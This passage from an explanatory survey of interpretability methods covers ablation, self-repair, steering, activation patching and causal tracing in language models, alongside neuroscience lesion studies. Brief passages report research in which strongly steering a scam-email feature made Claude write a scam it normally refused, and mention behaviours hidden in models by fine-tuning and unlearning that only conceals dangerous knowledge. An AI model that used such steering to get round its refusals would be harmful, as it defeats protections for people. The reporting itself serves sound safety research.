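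McGrath and colleagues ran a model on 1,209 factual prompts and replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on another prompt. When they replaced the output of a middle attention layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. A later attention layer sometimes added more to the logit than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. An earlier explanation was that networks learn such backups from dropout, a training method that switches units off at random, but this model was trained without dropout.

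In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the effect on ordinary text by removing single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is removed, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it more than made up for the loss.

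Part of this self-repair comes from LayerNorm, which divides the running total by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. If removing a head makes the total smaller, the division enlarges everything that remains, including the other evidence for the correct token. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this effect. For one head in the last layer of a small Pythia model, LayerNorm was the only thing that could respond to the ablation. Zeroing that head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even when the head had been adding to it.

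Rushing and Nanda thought that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues propose one: the parts that seem to step in have been working against the removed component all along. They gave four language models statements to judge true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then set the core to different doses and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the right verdict. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution of most directions roughly followed a straight line,

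*E* = own + *γλ*,

where "own" is the contribution at a dose of 0 and *γ* is the slope. If own is 0 and *γ* is −1, for example, the direction takes 1 away from the right verdict in a normal run, contributes nothing at a dose of 0 and adds 1 at a dose of −1. Someone who compared only the normal run with the ablated one might think that a backup had switched on, although the direction responds to the core in the same way throughout.

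Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 had a negative slope, and Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the response, much less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda estimated. This may be because replacing a neuron's activation with its value on the partner input doesn't necessarily shrink the running total. The experiments cover a single task with a one-word answer, so it is unclear how widely the explanation applies.

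Neighbouring layers can partly cancel each other even in networks that nobody has ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the running total and found this cancellation in five of seven model families. The cosine similarity of the layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the amount of cancellation by the next layer also changed. Removing a layer's output should therefore also remove some of that cancellation.

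Other researchers still describe backups that stay inactive until the main component fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used the same task on which Li and Janson compared ablation methods, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help produce the right name, "Mary". In the intact model, the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one by 2.57, and removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28. Earlier work had identified eight backup heads that compensate. Removing both the main heads and the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

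Gong and colleagues looked for such backups by measuring the effect of removing each remaining head, first with the three main heads in place and then without them, and ranking the heads by how much the effect grew. The ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score calculated from the intact model alone. The AUROC fell to 0.40 when the researchers first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method was not simply finding heads that matter more in any damaged network. They also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact network, even given its activations, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone.

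Ahmad and colleagues tested the same circuit in GPT-2 small. Their intervention could reach ten heads, and seven of them followed the straight-line rule, all as counterweights. Some heads may therefore really be dormant. Under either account, removing one component at a time underestimates what each one does in the intact model.

Some behaviours may have no strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the connections that four language models use to process animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. After removing the connections they had found, the researchers ran the same search on what was left and recovered almost nothing. They acknowledge that this second search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

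### Damage that misleads

Removing a component can also impair a behaviour for reasons unrelated to what the component does, most simply because the damage spreads to other parts. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, describes a trade-off in using drugs to inactivate an area. A drug that spreads beyond the target area can exaggerate the deficit, while one that misses part of the area can hide it.

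Even a perfectly confined injection can disturb areas that depend on the silenced one. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes a songbird study by Otchy and colleagues (2015). Suddenly silencing one forebrain region impaired the birds' song, apparently because it upset the activity of another region further along the pathway. The song recovered once that second region had adjusted, even though the first was still missing.

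A deficit that fades therefore has two possible explanations. Another area may have taken over the silenced area's function, or the silenced area may never have had that function, and its sudden silence disrupted the areas that do. The fading bias after LIP inactivation is consistent with both. Jeurissen and colleagues favour the first and can cite an earlier experiment in which electrically stimulating LIP neurons that represent one of the choices slightly biased monkeys towards that choice. The component whose value is 5 or 6 is a simple neural-network example of the second. Zeroing it does great damage because later layers rely on a constant unrelated to the concept.

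Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed that even exact removals can suggest the wrong function. They applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, then removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were each necessary for only one or two games.

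Some of these were transistors that only one game needed. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", as someone might by the usual reasoning, because the transistors carry out simple operations such as adding two binary digits. Only one of the three games happens to need a certain operation to start, but a fourth might need it too. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as a piece of arithmetic, instead of running a whole game. A language model that answers questions about dogs also does many things at once, including reading the question and producing grammatical text, so a component that it needs for those questions may have no particular connection with dogs.

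### Comparing the damage across tasks

One way to rule out general damage is to test the network on other tasks after the same removal. Suppose removing component A lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on task X and by 2 points on task Y. A may be specific to X, but X may just be harder, so that any damage affects it more. If removing component B lowers accuracy by 3 points on X and by 25 on Y, difficulty cannot explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this crossed pattern a double dissociation. It is good evidence that A and B do different things, but it doesn't show what either one does. Removing two transistors from a computer, one at a time, could produce the same pattern across two video games, even if neither transistor's function is specific to a game.

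A region can be selective for a concept and still fail this kind of test. Neurons in two neighbouring areas of the monkey's parietal cortex respond to the number of objects in view. In the ventral intraparietal area, each neuron fires most for a preferred number. In the lateral intraparietal area, firing rises or falls steadily with the number. In *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus*, DeWind, Peng and colleagues (2017) silenced each area in turn in one hemisphere of two monkeys. The monkeys had to choose between two groups of dots, picking the one with more red dots on some trials and the one with the redder colour on others. If either area specialised in number, silencing it should have harmed performance more on the number task than on the colour task.

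Silencing VIP slowed the monkeys' responses to dots on the opposite side by about the same amount in both tasks and had no detectable effect on accuracy. Silencing LIP affected both speed and accuracy. For dots on the opposite side in the second half of a session, accuracy fell from 86% to 81%. Silencing LIP impaired performance on the colour task at least as much as on the number task. The monkeys had been 5 points more accurate on colour than on number, and this difference shrank to 1 point. Only one of the two analyses of response times found slightly more slowing for number.

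These deficits were largest late in the session, whereas the bias in Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys faded. The drug may still have been spreading, or the monkeys may not have been able to compensate on these tasks. Compensation could also have hidden a small effect specific to number. DeWind and colleagues see a more basic limitation in using two tasks that both require seeing dots, comparing them and moving the eyes, since damage to any of these abilities would impair performance on both. A third task that the injections did not affect would have helped to narrow down the cause. The monkeys still performed well above chance, so they had not gone blind on one side or lost the ability to look there.

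With more components and tasks, the results form a grid, with a row for each removed component, a column for each task, and the drop in performance in each cell. If every component is specific to its own task, the large drops lie on the diagonal. A row of large drops suggests that many tasks need that component, and a column of large drops suggests that the task depends on many components.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, filled in such grids for five language models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much each part of the model mattered and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of the examples. They set these parts to zero and measured the drop in accuracy on new examples. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly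 chosen parts of the same types, because removing any large set of parts reduces a network's capacity.

When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, removing the circuit usually did more damage than removing random parts, so a study using only this test would have reported a necessary circuit for most tasks. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did, or 5.4 points more when a second method was used to choose the parts. The circuits for different tasks shared many of the same MLP blocks, so the accuracy losses mostly reflected damage to parts the tasks had in common.

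When the circuits were made of single neurons, removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's circuit. But few of the neurons that mattered for one example also mattered for others. In the median case, the shared circuit contained only 3.9% of the neurons that mattered for a given example, whereas a shared circuit made of heads and blocks contained 88.6% of the components that mattered. The neurons were specific to a task but did not describe how the model performed it in general.

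### Whether selective units matter more

If selectivity were a good guide to what a network uses, removing highly selective units should do the most damage. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in image classifiers. A common index of a unit's selectivity for a class is

(*μ*_max − *μ*_rest) / (*μ*_max + *μ*_rest),

where *μ*_max is its average activation on the class that excites it most and *μ*_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.43, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated. *Analyzing biological and artificial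 neural networks* (2018), a review that discusses the result, adds that removing most single neurons had little effect on accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy barely reflects damage confined to a few classes. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on three classes out of 1,000, overall accuracy falls by only 0.09 points. They found that removing a single unit could substantially reduce accuracy on particular classes, and that the unit's selectivity predicted this damage well but predicted the overall drop poorly. The neuron for cats' eyes that Ji and colleagues removed from ResNet-50 fits this pattern. Accuracy on cats is more relevant than overall accuracy to the claim that a unit detects cats.

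Redundancy is another reason for caution, because selective units may have backups, like unit A in the toy networks. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe a study that confirmed the original result for single units but found signs that selectivity was beneficial when the experimenters removed many units in succession. They also cite Ukita (2018), who studied a different kind of selectivity and found that removing units that responded strongly to lines at a particular angle harmed classification more than removing units with weaker preferences.

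Ablation can test only whether a trained network uses its selective units. To test whether networks need to develop such units, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that discouraged or encouraged class selectivity. They found that networks could learn the task without selectivity, and that in some cases selectivity made them worse. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they suggest that class selectivity in single neurons may mislead researchers trying to understand how networks work. That goes further than the experiment supports, because a network may depend on selective units after ordinary training even if it can learn to manage without them when training discourages them, as a monkey can learn to make decisions without LIP.

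Later work found that the answer also depends on when and how one tests the network. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class-selective neurons matter for learning during the first passes through the training data. It also describes a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos in which encouraging selectivity made networks more resistant to adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to cause errors), while discouraging it made them more resistant to natural distortions.

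In language models, very selective neurons can be very important. Ahmad and colleagues first noticed the one or two core neurons in their true-or-false task because their activations separated true statements from false ones most sharply, and these neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. A plausible label was a much poorer guide to importance. They also picked out other directions whose output weights raised or lowered the scores of words such as "true", "false" and "lie", but in the intact models some of these contributed nothing to the verdict and others worked against it.

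## Activating the component to test whether it is enough

Ablation can miss a component that has a backup, like unit A in the toy networks. Activating the component on an input that lacks the concept avoids this problem, because the backup doesn't stop the output from changing. But activating a component can produce an effect that it never has in ordinary use, as with unit E, which is inactive unless an experimenter activates it.

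### Steering and activation patching

Steering changes a layer's activations along a chosen direction while the model runs. If *h* is the layer's vector of activations and *v* is a direction of length 1, the later layers receive

*h* + *αv*

in place of *h*. The strength *α* sets the size of the push, and a negative strength pushes the opposite way. Experimenters often apply the push at every token while the model writes its answer. To fix the direction's activation at a chosen value *α* instead, whatever it was before, they add (*α* − *v*·*h*)*v*, where *v*·*h* is the activation before the change.

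Changing a sparse autoencoder feature takes an extra step because an autoencoder never reproduces the layer's activations, *h*, exactly. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the procedure. A program records the autoencoder's error, changes one feature's activation from *z* to *α*, rebuilds the layer's activations from the features and adds the error back. The reconstruction error cancels out, so the later layers receive *h* + (*α* − *z*)*d*, where *d* is the feature's direction.

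Activation patching takes the new value from another input. The experimenter picks two inputs that differ in the concept, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". The experimenter runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, records the component's activation, and inserts it into the run on the Colosseum prompt. To patch a single direction, one replaces *h* with

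*h* + (*v*·*h*′ − *v*·*h*)*v*,

where *h*′ is the layer's activations on the Eiffel Tower prompt. A common measure of the effect is the share of the difference between the two normal runs that the patch reproduces:

effect = (patched − Colosseum) / (Eiffel Tower − Colosseum).

Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −4 on the Colosseum prompt. If copying one layer's activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt raises this difference from −4 to 2, the effect is 6/8, or 75%. Copying in the other direction removes the information that led to "Paris", so it tests whether the component is necessary.

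A patched activation is a value that the component takes on some input, whereas a steered activation may be far larger than any that occurs naturally. But patching can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. A component that indicates "the next word is a city" has about the same activation on both prompts, so patching it changes almost nothing, even if the model needs it to answer.

### Controls

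An experimenter should steer at several strengths and compare them with the component's activations on real inputs. An effect that appears only at many times the highest natural activation is weak evidence of what the component normally does. The effect also may not grow steadily with steering strength, just as the bias from stimulating area MT disappeared when the current was too strong.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. One task was to write responses with a negative sentiment. Someone who tested this direction at only one strength would have given it one label and missed the other three tasks. Hewitt also trained two directions that each steered towards one task but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task. These results are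 counterexamples to two assumptions common among researchers, that adding more of a direction adds more of the same concept and that adding two directions combines their concepts.

Hewitt trained these directions to behave this way, so they do not show how often directions found by other methods would do so. Hewitt anticipates this objection and replies that nobody has defined what makes one direction more natural than another. Still, the four-task result shows that such directions can exist, and the easiest response is to test more strengths.

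The experimenter also needs to compare the effect with that of other pushes of the same size, since any large disturbance may change the output. Random directions are the usual comparison, but they are a weak one, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular direction that the later layers use. Pushing other neurons or features by the same amount is a stricter comparison.

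The website *Neuron Persona Library* reports how the language model Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 neurons was pushed up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 3.9%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. After a push to one neuron in layer 7, it said it was a smallpox virus. Making the model claim a strange identity is therefore weak evidence about what a neuron detects, because tens of thousands of other pushes do the same. A claim to be one particular thing is much rarer, so it is better evidence if the researcher predicted it from what the neuron responds to.

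Finally, the model has to keep working. The makers of the library first gave each neuron a push 1.25 times as long as the layer's typical activation vector. If the reply was incoherent, they tried again at 1, 0.75 and 0.5 times that length and kept the strongest coherent reply. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds this check into its score. A language model rates each steered response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the user's instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

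3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept),

which counts as zero if any rating is zero. A response that repeats "bridge" a hundred times may get 2 for the concept, but it gets 0 overall if it isn't fluent English.

### Stimulating face cells and memories

Stimulating face-selective areas affects how monkeys and people see faces. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, trained monkeys to sort noisy pictures into faces and other objects. A small current at a site with face-selective cells made the monkeys choose "face" more often, and the effect was larger at more selective sites. Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012), in *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*, report on an epilepsy patient with electrodes over two face-selective sites. When they turned on the current,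 the patient said that the face of the person in front of him had turned into somebody else's. Sham stimulation, with no current, produced no such change. The current distorted a face the patient was already looking at, much as the current in MT shifted a judgement the monkey was already making.

In memory experiments on mice, stimulation can even trigger behaviour that nothing in the surroundings prompts. Researchers can genetically mark the cells that are active while a mouse learns something and make those cells respond to light. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes such experiments on the dentate gyrus. When light activated the 4–6% of its cells that had been active during learning, the mice behaved as if they remembered what they had learned. Yet other studies had found that mice could still retrieve memories with the dentate gyrus silenced, although they had trouble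 forming new ones.

Both results depend on which cells the experimenters chose. Activating most of the dentate gyrus, instead of the few marked cells, impaired learning and retrieval. Silencing only the 6–9% of cells that had been active during learning impaired retrieval, but silencing a random set of the same size did not. Oddly, silencing those few cells impaired retrieval more than silencing the whole region did. Other areas may take over when the whole region is silenced, but the experiments also differed in when and for how long they silenced the cells. The review therefore recommends asking under what conditions the dentate gyrus is necessary, rather than whether it is.

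The random set of cells serves the same purpose as the randomly chosen parts that Li and Subramani removed from language models. The difference between activating a few cells and activating most of them also suggests that stimulating a whole layer of a network may not reveal what a small part of it does.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known steering experiment in a language model appeared in *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from the middle of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature fired at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and at pictures of the bridge. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest observed activation and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic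 briefly let the public talk to this version of the model, which brought up the bridge in answer to almost every question.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) explains that such experiments were meant to verify the features' labels. In a summary of the original work, Anthropic argued that the features shaped the model's behaviour as well as correlating with concepts in the text, because changing the features changed that behaviour.

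This is good evidence that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge. The researchers had chosen the label from the inputs that activated the feature, and the model then turned to the subject in that label, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But the model never sets the feature to ten times its natural maximum on its own, so the experiment doesn't show how much the feature contributes when someone simply asks about San Francisco. Testing lower strengths within the natural range and ablating the feature on ordinary text about the bridge would help to answer that.

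Steering alone would not have shown that the feature detects the bridge either. A feature that fired at every mention of San Francisco could also strongly raise the logits of "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge". Steering it would make the model bring up the bridge just as persistently, even though the feature would also fire on other San Francisco topics, such as cable cars. The recordings provided the evidence about detection, because they showed that the feature's strong activations were almost always on the bridge.

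Another of the steered features fired on scam emails. Claude normally refused to write such an email, but wrote one when the researchers activated the feature strongly enough. The feature may push the model towards writing scams, or activating it so strongly may disrupt whatever makes the model refuse. Activating other features equally strongly would help distinguish these explanations. Disruption is an unlikely explanation for the bridge experiment, because disruption alone would not make the model mention a particular landmark.

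The commentary *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* also questioned whether the features the researchers presented were typical. Three of the first four concerned physical objects, and the commentary found no test of whether randomly chosen features were equally easy to label. It also noted a finding that matters more for monitoring. When the model answered a multi-step question about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played, the features whose removal changed the answer most were not reliably the most active ones.

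Anthropic's follow-up in October 2024 tested 29 features related to social biases. Steering within a moderate range of strengths changed the model's answers without much harm to its general abilities, but stronger steering could make the model unusable. Some features also shifted biases other than the one in their label, an effect a researcher could not have predicted from the text that activated those features.

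### Good detectors and good steering directions

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering would confirm a feature's "ground truth" label, because it avoids the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues found, that a neuron's label changes with the dataset. It does avoid this problem, since the label no longer depends on a collection of top examples. But steering tests what the feature does to the output rather than what makes it fire, and the two can differ.

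The direction that perfectly detects a concept can differ from the direction that perfectly adds it. Let *c* be 1 if an input contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let *d* be something unrelated, such as how formal the text is. One neuron's activation is *c* + *d* and another's is *d*. Subtracting the second from the first gives *c*, so the detecting direction is (1, −1). Adding that direction to the activations for an input without the concept changes them from (*d*, *d*) to (*d* + 1, *d* − 1). Later layers that subtract the two will compute a concept value of 2, and those that read formality from the second neuron will get a value one unit too low. Adding (1, 0) instead gives (*d* + 1, *d*), exactly what an input with the concept would have produced.

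Sparse autoencoders use one set of weights to compute how active a feature is and another to write the feature's direction. Researchers steer with the second set.

AxBench tested detection and steering with the same concepts in two versions of the language model Gemma 2. Difference in means, which uses the direction from the average activations without the concept to the average activations with it, was among the best methods for detection. For steering, telling the model in the prompt to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoder features were not competitive at either task. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the comparison with prompting is not quite fair, because the developers had trained these models to follow instructions. AxBench also compares whole methods, so it does not show whether the features that detected best also steered worst.

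Arad and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature an input score and an output score. Both scores use the tokens whose logits the feature's direction would raise most if it went straight to the model's output. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text on which the feature fires, and the output score measures how well they match the effect of steering on what the model writes. Features with high output scores steered much better than others, while features with high input scores steered relatively poorly, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. Few features scored high on both. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. The researchers tested only Gemma 2 models and steered with one feature at a time, so combinations of features may behave differently.

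Jørgensen and Hansen found that the labels caused part of the problem in AxBench. They labelled features in Gemma 2 9B by comparing when each feature fired with the tags that users had attached to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They also discarded features with low output scores and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With these changes, steering came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but remained behind prompting. Even when they chose features only by how well the activations matched the tags, steering produced the labelled concept surprisingly often. Accurate labels therefore make good detectors look much better at steering than AxBench suggested.

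Some apparent mismatches may also arise because an autoencoder divides one concept among several features, as when a "pig" feature absorbs "mammal". *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, the features whose activations were most closely related to a behaviour were not the best set for steering towards it. Features whose directions resembled that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, so adding them to the selection could help. *Aggregate and conquer* (2025) finds directions that predict a concept in each layer, then combines them across layers both to detect the concept and to steer towards it.

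Still, a change that a detector picks up easily may barely affect what the model writes. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) asked language models to match each of 60 statements from a personality questionnaire to one of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness. For each trait, they ranked neurons in Llama 3 8B by how well high activations picked out its statements. To steer the model from one trait towards another, they set the most selective neurons for the new trait near the top of their normal range and those for the original trait near the bottom.

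They first did this to 30% of the neurons in layer 16, where a probe identified the traits most accurately. For some traits, the probe's classification switched to the intended trait more than 80% of the time, but the model's own answer almost never did. Intervening on 30% of neurons throughout the model was more effective, switching the model's answer about 50% of the time for the trait that worked best. For agreeableness and negative emotionality, the answer often switched to extraversion instead.

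The strong effect on the probe is not very surprising, because Harada and Hamada had selected neurons that distinguished the traits and then changed them in the layer that the probe reads. The weak effect on the model's answers is more informative, because the intervention was so large. They suggest that other parts of the model counteract the intervention. They do not report the effect of changing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear how much of the effect on the answers depended on the neurons' selectivity.

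Individual neurons also did better at steering than at detection in Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, work from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the model's running total. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and by what they add, either with a Claude agent or with a simple search for similar descriptions. They then used the neurons without any further training. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword search but usually fell short of classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering directions, they worked about as well as trained methods. (In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, the same researchers argue that neurons are easier to interpret by what they add than by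 what excites them.)

The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately hidden in a model through fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. For a developer with a "deception" component, the comparison with classifiers matters most. If suppressing the component makes the model more honest, the developer has a reason to use it for control, but not to trust it to detect deception.

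### A patch along a route the network never used

Patching avoids unnaturally large activations, but patching only part of a layer can still create a combination of activations that never occurs otherwise. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* For example, a layer might have two neurons with activations (*c*, 0), where *c* is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. The output depends only on the second activation. Since that activation is always 0, the output is also 0, and the network doesn't use the concept.

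We can patch the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2 from an input with the concept, whose activation is (1, 0), into an input without it, whose activation is (−1, 0). Their values along *v* are 1/√2 and −1/√2. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the second activation. The result is (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1. The table compares this with other patches between the same two inputs.

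| What the experimenter copies | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The first number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The value along the diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

The diagonal combines a neuron that varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output, like unit B in the toy networks, with one that can affect the output but never varies, like unit E. The patch uses the difference in the first neuron's activation to change the second's, which no ordinary input changes.

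The mistake is harder to notice if the network does use the concept somewhere else. Add a third neuron, so that the activations are (*c*, 0, *c*), and let the output be twice the second number plus the third. The normal output is now *c*. The same diagonal patch gives (0, 1, −1) and an output of 2 − 1 = 1, which is what the network produces when the concept is present. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the diagonal carries the concept, although the network relies entirely on the third neuron. Copying both of the first two numbers would expose the mistake, because the output would stay at −1.

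Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in real language models, both when the models completed a sentence with the right name and when they recalled facts. The risk is greatest when a program searches for a direction that makes the patch succeed, because the search selects for any direction that changes the output, however it does so. They do not reject the method altogether. In the names task, earlier work had already traced which parts of the model carry the relevant information, and a direction found in those parts passed their checks.

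Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the definition of an illusion is so broad that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. As a result, the checks could reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would themselves accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions, but said the examples had advanced the field.

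The reply weakens the claim that such illusions are common, but it does not change the arithmetic in the table. If patching a direction changes the output and patching the whole layer does not, the researcher needs to explain why. Sometimes the explanation is harmless, as when another part of the layer might cancel the effect when the whole layer is patched. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate how the patch changes the output before discarding the direction.

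### Where a fact is and where an edit works

If patching could locate where a model stores a fact, we would expect that to be the best place to change the fact. Researchers had relied on this idea to edit language models. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the activations for "Space Needle", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations in one layer at a time to see which layers brought the answer back. This method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. It often pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the model, and changing the weights there could make the model give a new answer.

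In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) measured, for many facts, how strongly tracing pointed to each layer and how well an edit to that layer replaced the fact. The two measurements were essentially unrelated. Edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did. The researchers also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing helped to predict success for only one kind, and even then much less than the choice of layer did.

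The results of tracing and editing can both be right because the two methods test different things. Tracing shows where restoring information is enough to recover an answer that the noise destroyed. An edit only needs to add something that later layers will use, and it can do this at many layers because every layer adds to the same running total. Makelov and colleagues showed that when patching a direction changes a recalled fact, there is a small change to the weights that has a similar effect. They also showed that such directions exist even in layers that do not normally supply the fact. A successful edit may therefore work like the diagonal patch, by using a route that was inactive until the edit changed the weights.

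## Tracing what a neuron reads and what it writes

Researchers can examine the connections between a network's neurons to distinguish a route the network normally uses from one that only an experiment has opened. Every connection has a weight, the number that sets its strength, and anyone who has the network has all of its weights. Neuroscientists rarely have comparable information about a brain. Those who recorded from MT could find out what made a cell fire, but they had no list of the cells that excited it or the cells it excited.

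In the toy networks, the wiring is enough to distinguish all five units. For example, nothing reads unit B, and unit A and its backup reach the output by separate connections. Wiring also doesn't depend on a choice of inputs, whereas the top-activating examples of BERT's neurons changed from one dataset to another. But a large language model has billions of weights, and hardly any are exactly zero, so researchers have to work out which ones matter.

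### How a neuron in a language model works

The running total that a language model keeps for each token is a list of several thousand numbers. A neuron in an MLP layer reads this total, meaning that it computes weighted sums of the numbers, and then adds something of its own. In models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3, each neuron has two lists of weights for reading, *g* (the gate) and *u*, and a third list, *w*, for writing. If *x* is the running total after some rescaling, the neuron's activation is

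*a* = SiLU(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*), where SiLU(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*)),

and the neuron adds *a* × *w* to the running total. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the neuron does very little unless the gate's sum is positive.

The table shows this calculation for a running total made up of three numbers, with *g* = (2, −1, 0), *u* = (1, 0, 1) and *w* = (0, 0, 0.5).

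| Running total | *g*·*x* | SiLU(*g*·*x*) | *u*·*x* | Activation | The neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.72 | (0, 0, 2.86) |
| (2, 1, −4) | 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.72 | (0, 0, −2.86) |
| (0, 4, 2) | −4 | −0.07 | 2 | −0.14 | (0, 0, −0.07) |

Many different inputs can open the gate, but the neuron can only add a multiple of *w*. Shone and Dunlap therefore describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Because the activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive, researchers often study the two signs separately and call them the neuron's poles. Researchers who collect only the highest activations would miss the negative pole.

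The same weights determine how neurons affect each other. An activation of *a* in the earlier neuron changes the gate sum of a later neuron with gate weights *g*′ by *a* × (*g*′·*w*), ignoring the rescaling and the effects of any layers in between. If *g*′ = (0, 0, 2), the product *g*′·*w* is 1, so the first input in the table raises the later neuron's gate sum by 5.72. If *g*′ = (3, 1, 0), the product is 0, so the earlier neuron cannot directly change that sum on any input.

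A strong connection shows only that one neuron can affect another. Unit E has such a connection but has no effect through it, because no picture turns the unit on. Researchers therefore use a method called attribution, which multiplies weights by activations to calculate how much each earlier neuron contributed to a later one on a particular input.

### Seven arguments for curve detectors

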